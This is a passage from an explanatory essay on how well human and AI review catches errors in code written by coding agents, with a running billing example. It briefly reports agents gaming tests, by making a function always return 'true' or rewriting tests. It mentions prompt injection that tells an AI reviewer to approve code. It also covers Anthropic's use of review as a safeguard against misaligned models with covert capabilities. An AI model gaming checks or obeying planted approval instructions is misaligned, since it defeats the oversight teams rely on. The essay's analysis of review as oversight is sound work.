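    $60 at noon on 5 March
When the manager asks for last month's total on 10 March
Then the total is $140
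```

Programmers call this a scenario. It comes from behaviour-driven development, in which teams write examples that non-programmers can read and a tool can run as tests. The manager can check the last line without knowing Python. Version three fails the scenario because it returns $100, and the version that uses calendar months in UTC fails because it returns $40.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers find errors without being given the rule the code should follow. Each of its three experiments used five Python functions, each with one planted bug, and each reviewer examined every function five times. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook programming mistakes, and Claude found all of them every time. In the second, the functions broke conventions from fields such as insurance and finance. Claude found three of the bugs in every run,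 a fourth in four of the five runs, and the fifth in none. The bug it never found was in a function that estimated an interest rate between two known rates by drawing a straight line, although the bond market's convention is to use logarithms. In all five runs, Claude raised a different concern and declared the function correct.

The third experiment compared four reviewers on five more specialised rules. The table shows how many of the five runs found each bug.

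| Rule that the function broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much reserve fuel an aircraft needs | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How to check a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function used the jet reserve for piston aircraft and the piston-aircraft reserve for jets. Claude said in every run that the swapped figures were the official ones.

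The scenarios caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman had written each one to expose a known bug, and an everyday specification could easily omit the relevant case. With five functions per experiment, the detection rates are only a rough indication. They also depended on small clues in the code. Amazon Q found the gas bug in all five runs at first, but in only two after Zietsman removed an unused import. The experiments included no human reviewers. A pilot might have noticed the fuel error immediately, but a programmer with no knowledge of aviation would have had as little information as the models.

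A mistake in the second experiment shows how stating a convention helps. The description at the top of each function originally gave the convention, so Claude could check the code against it. Zietsman had to rewrite the descriptions to find out what Claude could do when the convention wasn't stated.

Agents still misread written requirements, as many of the failures in Wang and colleagues' FeatureArc experiment showed. Documentation can also cause errors. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that agents sometimes treat a documented decision as much stricter than the team intended.

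Reviewing the agent's plan gives people another chance to correct a misunderstanding. A plan for version three might read, "Add up payments from the past 30 days, using UTC dates." The manager could object to that sentence without reading any code. But a plan that just said, "Calculate last month's total," would repeat the ambiguity, and the manager would approve it. A list of assumptions or a worked example would be more useful than a list of files to edit.

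One engineering manager whom Newman and colleagues interviewed asks his team to write a plan that explains the design and the reasons for it, and to keep the plan with the change. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that people check whether a change "does what the plan intended". This check can catch departures from the plan, but a change that follows a mistaken plan will pass. Neither source measures how many errors plan review prevents.

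However, in Newman and colleagues' survey, more respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting a change. Agents can build a prototype so quickly that some teams review the design and the code together. A prototype can also expose a misunderstanding, for example if the manager knows that the customer on the screen spent $140 last month. But by then the author has already finished the code and may be reluctant to start again.

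### What the author can do before submitting

Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies their teams had used to cope with the problems of review, and which two had helped most. The table shows 11 of the 14 strategies and omits those about tools, budgets and quality targets.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
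| Reviewers learn what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code base | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team improves how it assigns changes to reviewers | 26% | 12% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
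| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Authors explain how they used AI and how well they understand the change | 18% | 10% |
| The team offers training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| The team discusses its norms for review | 22% | 3% |

The ranking favours common strategies because people can judge only those they have encountered. Self-review was a top-two choice for about 65% of the people who had encountered it, compared with 71% for information about the author's intent and 82% for training. The training figure is based on fewer than 80 people, some of whom may have had few other strategies to choose from.

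Newman and colleagues caution that a strategy people report as helpful may not improve review. The question also covered the difficulties of review in general, so self-review could have ranked first because it removes small faults and failed builds. That would save reviewers a lot of irritation without exposing any conceptual errors.

Self-review can expose a conceptual error when the author knows what the request meant and checks the change against it. But an author who thinks "last month" means 30 days will probably approve version three, however carefully they read it. AI review before submission was also the top choice in a separate question about AI, and 69% of respondents had used it or seen it used. It can clear away small faults, which leaves the human reviewer more time to consider the purpose of the change. But the AI's advice can also introduce errors. One interviewee had seen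 authors create problems in the code by following comments that sounded sensible but were wrong.

A statement of intent gives the reviewer something to compare with the diff. If the description of version three called for a total for the previous calendar month in the customer's time zone, the code's 30-day total would contradict it. But if the agent wrote the description from its own code, the description would say 30 days and match the diff. The statement therefore needs to come from the original request or the person who made it.

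Small changes are easier to read. In an experiment by Baum and colleagues, developers found swapped arguments about twice as often in a small change as in a large one. But splitting a large change can separate lines that only make sense together. Size also wasn't the problem with version three, which is a few lines long.

Authors can also supply evidence that a change works. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the agent something to run or compare against, such as tests or a screenshot of the intended design, and asks it to show the output (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). This evidence is more convincing when the expected result comes from outside the agent's work. For the shop, the author could run the function for a real customer and attach the result alongside an invoice that the accounts department had already checked.

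### Guided reading and independent tests

Reviewers seem to gain little from checks that aren't aimed at a particular requirement. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants repaired 65% of the silent defects when they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements, but only 6% when they did more general checks or none. Participants chose their own checks, so part of the gap may reflect differences in skill.

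A checklist can alert reviewers to risks they wouldn't think of. In an experiment in Dunsmore's thesis, some students used a checklist, some read the code in a systematic order, and others followed a typical use of the program through the code. Those with the checklist found the most faults on average. This is encouraging, but the students were inspecting human-written code, and a checklist covers only what its author anticipated. To lead a reviewer of version three to the customer's record, a checklist would need a specific question such as "Which time zone applies to each date?" rather than a general one such as "Is the logic correct?"

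Detailed instructions seem to make less difference to AI reviewers. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, compared a structured procedure with a plain request to find faults. The AI reviewed five files in which a quality-assurance engineer had already identified eight problems. It fully identified two of them with the structured procedure and none with the plain request. When Kwon repeated the comparison in separate sessions and scored the results without knowing which instructions had produced them, the scores were 6 and 5 out of 24. In a later test with 184 runs, the structured procedure did no better than a one-sentence instruction, and the choice of model mattered more.

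Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports a similar result. It tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave, and the simplest methods worked best. Neither result shows that people should abandon checklists, since a person may forget to check something that a model would check without a list.

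Running the code can expose an error that reading doesn't. The beginners in Zi and colleagues' study often worked out what a function was supposed to return and assumed it did, but running the function shows what it actually returns. It helps to write down the expected answer first, using only the request, because people who see a plausible result can come to believe it was what they wanted.

A reviewer who wants an agent to write tests should also give a fresh session the request without the code, because models in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment wrote better tests when the faulty code was not in the conversation. But if the request gives the period only as "last month", the new session could interpret it as 30 days too.

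### Spending human attention by risk

A team that can't read every change closely has to decide which ones people should read. Of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' question about attention, 36% decide how closely to read a change by assessing its risk, and 57% concentrate on selected parts of a change. No strategy was clearly the most helpful.

The Claude Code team has automated much of this decision. Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code, and Osmani, Lunt and Wang describe how a change reaches users:

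1. Before the author submits the change, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter. A second agent reviews the diff without the first agent's conversation.
2. After submission, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. A separate review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge, as do failed automatic checks.
3. A classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve.
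4. The automatic checks run again on the latest version of the code. The team then releases the change to Anthropic's employees first and to other users in stages, behind a switch that can turn it off.

Some files, including those for billing, always require a person's approval, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process. The AI reviewer stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink, a limit the team set after one change went through more than 50 rounds overnight. The team also turns every past incident into a test for the AI reviewer, and adopts changes to the reviewer only if they improve its score. In March 2026, when Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, people still made every approval decision.

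From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the process did not cause a surge of obviously broken code, but weaker evidence about how many errors got through. If, for example, the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5%, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, the number of reverted changes would have risen from 50 to 60.

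The revert rate can also fall for other reasons. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5, in July, so the agents may have written better code. Engineers can deal with a fault by turning the feature off or adding a fix, and neither counts as a revert. A conceptual error that nobody notices never leads to a revert either. There was also no comparison group, and Anthropic sells the tools it describes.

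The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. This saves time, but if the author and the agent misunderstand each other, there may be no second person to notice. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody has a complete picture of the code base. If so, the classifier has to send each change to someone who understands the part it affects.

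paddo objects that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's own projects, models from other companies reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of 51 such reviews found a serious bug. One of the bugs counted a refund twice after a payment service failed to respond in time. These reviews covered only about ten changes, a single large change accounted for 12 of the 29, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review.

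Sorting changes by risk is particularly weak against conceptual errors, because the classifier has to flag a change as risky before anyone has noticed the error. Meta's RADAR system, which approves some low-risk changes automatically, also scores each change with a risk model. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post on adapting the idea to OpenAI's Codex, includes a short script that blocks changes in sensitive folders, such as `payments/`, until a person reviews them. If version three were in a folder called `reports/`, the script would not block it, even if the shop used the total to calculate customers' discounts. To set up such a rule well, a team has to know what the program's results are used for.

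Newman and colleagues point out that directing reviewers to the risky parts of a change can also make them worse at finding faults elsewhere. They suggest that tools should show how uncertain their risk ratings are.

### Proving that code meets its specification

Formal verification could remove much of the need to read code. A person or an AI system states a property in a formal language and writes a proof that the code has it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step.

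Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. The researchers turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that no input could cause the failures the tests looked for.

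The proofs cover 239 entry points (places where a test passes data to a library), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally on a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

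The same kind of specification suits so many libraries because hardly anyone wants a program to crash. But version three doesn't crash either. To rule out its error, somebody has to specify the billing rule, and the rule could take either of these forms:

```
Specification A
For every list of orders and every time "now":
  the result is the sum of the amounts of all paid orders
  whose UTC payment date is no earlier than
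  today's UTC date minus 30 days.
```

Specification B
For every customer and every time "now":
  the result is the sum of the amounts of all the customer's
  paid orders whose payment date, in the customer's time zone,
  falls in the calendar month before the current one.
```

An agent could prove that version three meets specification A for every possible list of past orders. The proof would be valid, but the customer in Tokyo would still get a total of $100 instead of $140. An attempt to prove that it meets specification B would fail, because the function never receives the customer's time zone and the payment on 5 March is a counterexample. Attempting a proof therefore reveals the error only if the specification is B, and an agent that had misunderstood the manager would choose A.

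Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result." They work for Runtime Verification, a company that does formal verification for clients. In one of their examples, an AI system translated a false statement into a formal language: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. The correct answer is 45. The system made *x* a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the translated statement could never be false and the wrong answer became provable.

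Experts also approve faulty specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for AI systems that write verified code, and found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Sosso and colleagues also found that the benchmark's scoring fails when two specifications express different but defensible readings of a task, as A and B do.

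The model that a proof describes may also differ from the program. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which Claude had to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude's description passed every check, but it was essentially the version in the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives a blockchain example in which verification could miss errors because the code had diverged from the proved model.

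Some projects avoid this gap by proving properties of the compiled program itself. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) did this for the software behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions. The checker verifies the rest, so people have about 250 times less to read. But 26,000 lines is still a lot, and an error in them could undermine the proofs.

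Even a correct proof does not cover the software that runs the verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer tested a verified compression program and found a buffer overflow, a dangerous memory error, in the software that ran it.

Formal specifications can catch errors that ordinary tests miss. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* presents cases in which a specification distinguishes faulty merged code from its later fix, while the project's own tests cannot. Developers had already found and fixed these bugs, which makes it much easier to know what to specify. For a new change, someone has to know the rule in advance. A colleague in accounts who reads neither Python nor formal logic could object to the 30 days in specification A if someone showed them an accurate plain-language version.

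## How far can oversight of AI agents rest on human review?

Few changes come with a formal proof, so a team's control over its coding agents usually depends on a person who reads a diff and approves it. This review counts as oversight only if it could stop a bad change. The reviewer has to understand the change, be able to detect the errors that matter, have enough time to look for them, and be free to reject the change.

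### Do reviewers meet these conditions?

Developers who use an agent generally know what they asked for, but they leave many details to it. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Counting back 30 days for "last month" looks like a decision about how to do it, but it changes the total the shop's manager gets. A colleague who reviews the change starts out knowing even less than the developer. Reviewers also can't easily tell whether they have understood a change. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants were nearly as confident when they had missed a silent defect as when they had repaired it.

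Reviewers' ability to detect errors varies widely. The same participants repaired fewer than half of the silent defects, with large differences between tasks. None of the experiments measured how many conceptual errors people catch in agents' pull requests during ordinary work, so a team can't assume that its own reviewers do as well as the participants did.

The time available to review each change is easier to estimate. The median respondent to the survey by Newman and colleagues spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Someone who reviews 20 changes in eight hours has 24 minutes for each. If the number of changes triples, the same eight hours allow only eight minutes for each. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues needed an average of 10.8 minutes to deal with a silent defect in one short function, although that included repairing it.

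Reviewers have formal power to refuse a change, because GitHub can block a merge until someone approves it. Open-source maintainers appear to use this power, since projects in the data set that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used left 23% of agents' pull requests unmerged. An employee may find it harder to refuse a colleague's change when the company has set a target for merged pull requests. Reviewers also can't refuse changes they never see, and at one company with such a target, studied by He and colleagues, about a third of pull requests had no human reviewer by April 2026.

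### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes a version of these conditions law by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

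The articles do not specify how many errors an overseer has to catch. Being aware of automation bias may not help much by itself. Zi and colleagues reminded students that the code might contain bugs, but nearly all of them still trusted a faulty function at least once.

High-risk systems include those used for hiring or credit scoring and those that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. Writing software is not listed as a high-risk use, so Article 14 does not generally require a person to review a coding agent's pull requests. If an agent writes part of a hiring system, the article covers how recruiters oversee the finished system's recommendations, which is a different task from reading its code.

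Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products, so the original date may no longer hold.

### How many errors escape

A simple formula shows how the volume of code, the agent's error rate and the reviewers' detection rate combine:

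```
escaped errors = changes × error rate × (1 − detection rate)
```

Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a year, 10% of them reach review with an error, and reviewers catch half of those errors. Fifty errors then get past review each year. The table shows what happens if agents triple the number of changes. All the figures are made up.

| Situation | Changes | Error rate | Detection rate | Escaped errors |
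|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| More changes, equally good review | 3,000 | 10% | 50% | 150 |
| More changes, weaker review | 3,000 | 10% | 35% | 195 |
| The same, with half the error rate | 3,000 | 5% | 35% | 98 |
| The same, with about a quarter of the error rate | 3,000 | 2.6% | 35% | 51 |

Most of the rise from 50 to 195 escaped errors comes from the larger number of changes, not from weaker review. The share of changes that contain one rises only from 5% to 6.5%. A team that tracks this share might see little difference, even though its customers encounter almost four times as many errors.

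Better agents can offset the rise in escaped errors, but with three times as many changes and the weaker review, their error rate would have to drop from 10% to about 2.6% to bring the number back to its original level. Even that wouldn't be enough if reviewers became less alert as errors got rarer, as people do in visual search. If reviewers caught only 20% of errors, for example, 62 would escape instead of 51.

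The team could also add an AI reviewer. People miss 195 of the 300 wrong changes in the third row. If an AI reviewer caught 60% of the 300, and its misses were independent of people's, 78 would escape both reviews. But if it caught every error that people catch, plus some others, 120 would escape, and human review would catch nothing that the AI missed.

Conceptual errors can make this worse. If 60 of the 300 wrong changes break a rule that neither the human nor the AI reviewers know, all 60 will probably pass review, however many reviewers the team adds. Telling the existing reviewers the rule would help more.

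The formula gives a mislabelled chart and a wrong invoice the same weight. A team that cares mainly about serious errors would have to estimate how often those errors alone occur and how often they are caught, and few teams have the data to do so.

### Software that no person reviews

StrongDM, a security software company, has a three-person AI team whose rules forbid people to write or review its code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by StrongDM's chief technology officer, describes what the team does instead.

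The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as passing a test by making a function always return "true". An agent can also rewrite a test stored alongside the code. The team therefore writes scenarios that describe what a user does from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the code base. A language model estimates what share of the program's runs would probably satisfy the user.

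Agents also built working imitations of services that the software connects to, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on them without fees or usage limits, and can test failures that would be too dangerous to cause in the real services. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) reports that the imitations' developer checks them against widely used client libraries for the real services. These libraries give the agents a standard to match that they did not write themselves.

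The best argument for this approach is that it tests the software's behavior in far more situations than a person could work through while reading a diff. Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to having an outside team try hard to break a product, which he calls expensive but highly effective. The approach also fits Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that models write better tests when they haven't seen the faulty code.

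Willison still asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the code and its tests. Hiding the scenarios stops an agent from tailoring its code to them, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding in the scenarios. If the person who wrote the shop's scenario thought "last month" meant 30 days, version three would pass. If the scenario gave no expected total, a language model might well decide that $100 would satisfy the manager. StrongDM's *Factory* says that people at the company still specify what they want and correct the system as a whole. The team therefore depends heavily on how well they do this.

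Willison also objects to the cost. McCarthy suggests a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI use for each engineer. Willison calculates this as $20,000 a month. That covers both writing and checking the software, but Willison finds the method far less interesting at that price.

McCarthy doesn't report how many faults reached customers, so outsiders can't compare the company's results with those of a team that reviews its code. He writes that since late 2024, agents working on long tasks have tended to build on correct work instead of accumulating errors. In the later FeatureArc experiment, however, agents seldom retested earlier stages and usually missed the errors they had left there.

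### The argument for ending mandatory review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that teams should stop requiring a person to approve every change. He claims that agents can now find defects, enforce a project's conventions and explain changes to the team at lower cost than people can. He bases his argument on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

His strongest argument is against the common practice of having an agent write code and a person approve it. He argues that reviewers can't see subtle errors in a long diff, so they approve it because the code looks right and the tests pass. The team then waits for a review that gives it little protection. He would have an independent agent review each change and involve a person only if that agent is uncertain or the change exceeds an agreed level of risk.

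Parts of this argument have good support. Waits for review grew at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, and silent approvals roughly doubled for the median reviewer at the company He and colleagues studied. Review also takes a substantial share of developers' time, which Monperrus puts at 10% to 15% of their hours in large organisations. Newman and colleagues report 6 to 10 hours a week, which would be 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week, though they surveyed only people who had recently commented on the company's development platform.

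Other parts of Monperrus's argument are weaker. He claims that people approve agents' code without real scrutiny, but the paper he cites is from 2015, long before coding agents existed. Reviewers at Chen and Stratton's firms wrote more comments per change after adopting agents, which would be surprising if scrutiny had generally collapsed. He also relies on agents' scores on SWE-bench, but maintainers would have rejected many of the solutions that passed. And he describes agents' reviews as deterministic, although Claude's results in Song's experiment varied widely between runs.

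On CRBugBench, the best AI reviewer found many bugs that had surfaced only after the code was merged, which is a strong argument for using one alongside human reviewers. But it missed more than a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, so Yang and colleagues conclude that people should stay involved in review.

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may silently approve a change that would have made a person hesitate. He suggests requiring several different models to agree, and training them to say when they don't know. Agreement adds less protection when the models miss the same errors. Admitting uncertainty would help only if the AI noticed that it lacked information, which Claude failed to do with the bond-market function in Zietsman's experiment. Monperrus also notes that an attacker can hide instructions in code that tell an AI reviewer to approve it. He knows of no complete defence,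 and human reviewers don't have this weakness.

He would still keep people for long-lived design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements the agents haven't been given. Version three is in the last group, but nothing in the code shows that the shop has its own definition of "last month", so the coding agent and the AI reviewer could both be confident, and the change would then never reach a person.

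### The argument for requiring a person's approval

OWASP and Debian require human review of every pull request. Their guidelines give security and the need for human responsibility as reasons, according to Newman and colleagues. This is practical because a person looks at every change, even if nobody has recognised it as risky. Someone can also be asked why a harmful change was accepted.

Even Monperrus concedes that legal and organisational rules assume a named person made the decision, so automated approval leaves a gap in accountability when a change causes harm. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) similarly argues that StrongDM's approach reverses how people assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation is not ready for it. Newman and colleagues cite a study by Alami and colleagues, who found that AI review tools also reduce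 a team's collective accountability, partly because an AI reviewer can't reciprocate as a colleague would.

Monperrus replies that ethical questions, such as whether a change invades users' privacy, belong in setting requirements and in monitoring after release. The team has usually decided what to build before a pull request arrives. That is a fair point about planned features, but an agent can also decide what to build while writing the code, for example by recording more customer data than anyone asked for.

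The more serious problem with requiring human approval for every change is that people can approve a change without understanding it. Someone with eight minutes to review a change they can't follow can still click "approve", and will then take the blame for an error they had little chance of finding. Some researchers cited by Newman and colleagues accept that people should review changes but want tools that force them to engage critically, warning that "oversight degrades the overseer". The rule would be more convincing if teams also limited how many changes each person had to approve.

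### Can people judge only intent and design?

Many developers are moving towards having AI tools check the details while people judge whether a change does the right thing in a sensible way. People would then spend their limited time on the questions that AI reviewers are least able to answer. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of the 322 people who answered the question said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as intent and design, while 14% disagreed. One interviewee expected that automating the lower-level work would allow "much richer higher-level review".

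Kamalı and colleagues propose that reviewers supervise several specialised agents, which would help to prepare a pull request, add background information, choose reviewers, examine the code and record lessons for later changes. People would still make the important decisions. Their main argument is that review depends on the steps before it. For instance, a reviewer can't compare a change with its purpose if nobody wrote the purpose down when the work began. They present this as a vision for future research and have not tested whether reviewers in such a system would find more errors.

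An error of intent can be in a single detail. A reviewer who looked only at the purpose and overall design of version three would see a function that adds up a customer's payments for last month, which is what the manager asked for. They would miss the error, which is in the number 30 and the choice of UTC. A reviewer who relied on the agent's summary would also risk being misled by it. In Leith's study of Extractor, about one in ten of the agent's explanations of existing code was inaccurate.

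People can therefore judge intent best when they see what a change does in a particular case. A manager who sees that the function returns $100 for the customer in Tokyo can object without reading the code, but couldn't if shown only the words "last month's total". This kind of review could suit people who know the business but don't program, although somebody still has to pick a case where the right and wrong interpretations give different answers.

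StrongDM, Monperrus and the supporters of high-level review all want people to decide what software should do. They disagree mainly about whether anyone should then read the code, and what should trigger that review. The argument for skipping human review is reasonable for routine changes with complete, independently written checks, but much weaker where the rules are unwritten, because the checks are likely to leave out the same rules as the code.

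### How Anthropic checks its own AI-written code

The companies that build coding agents also use them to write their own software. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code at Anthropic by June 2026, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. According to the website Tokenfeed, the company thinks this overstates the real gain in productivity. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* reports that, according to the company's internal data, AI-written code was worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly as good by mid-2026.

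If each line were as likely to be wrong as before, eight times as much code would contain eight times as many errors. If reviewers used to miss half of the errors, they would now have to miss only about 6% to let through the same number. Tokenfeed also reports Anthropic's estimate that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the issues that human reviewers missed. Even with that help, if human reviewers still missed half of the errors, more than five times as many would get through as before. The true increase is probably smaller, since agents can use more lines than a person would for the same task, and longer code doesn't necessarily contain proportionally more errors.

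Anthropic relies on review to guard against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as well as to maintain ordinary software quality. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists reviews of pull requests among its "blocking interventions", along with measures such as sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated computing environment. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production code bases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Review is therefore one of the safeguards against harm from the same models that write most of the code. Evidence about honest mistakes does not settle how well review would catch flaws that a model introduced deliberately.

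Anthropic's case depends partly on its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without being noticed. It also considers mitigation of catastrophic harm likely if it already knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in some contexts. For misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, it rates mitigation only as "somewhat likely". It lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. In that case, preventing harm would depend more on safeguards such as code review.

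Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had limited means of checking Anthropic's claims. They worked only from the company's internal version of the risk report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. They expect different terms for future reviews. For this one, they had less access than an engineer who can open the repository and run the code, and they could not block a merge.
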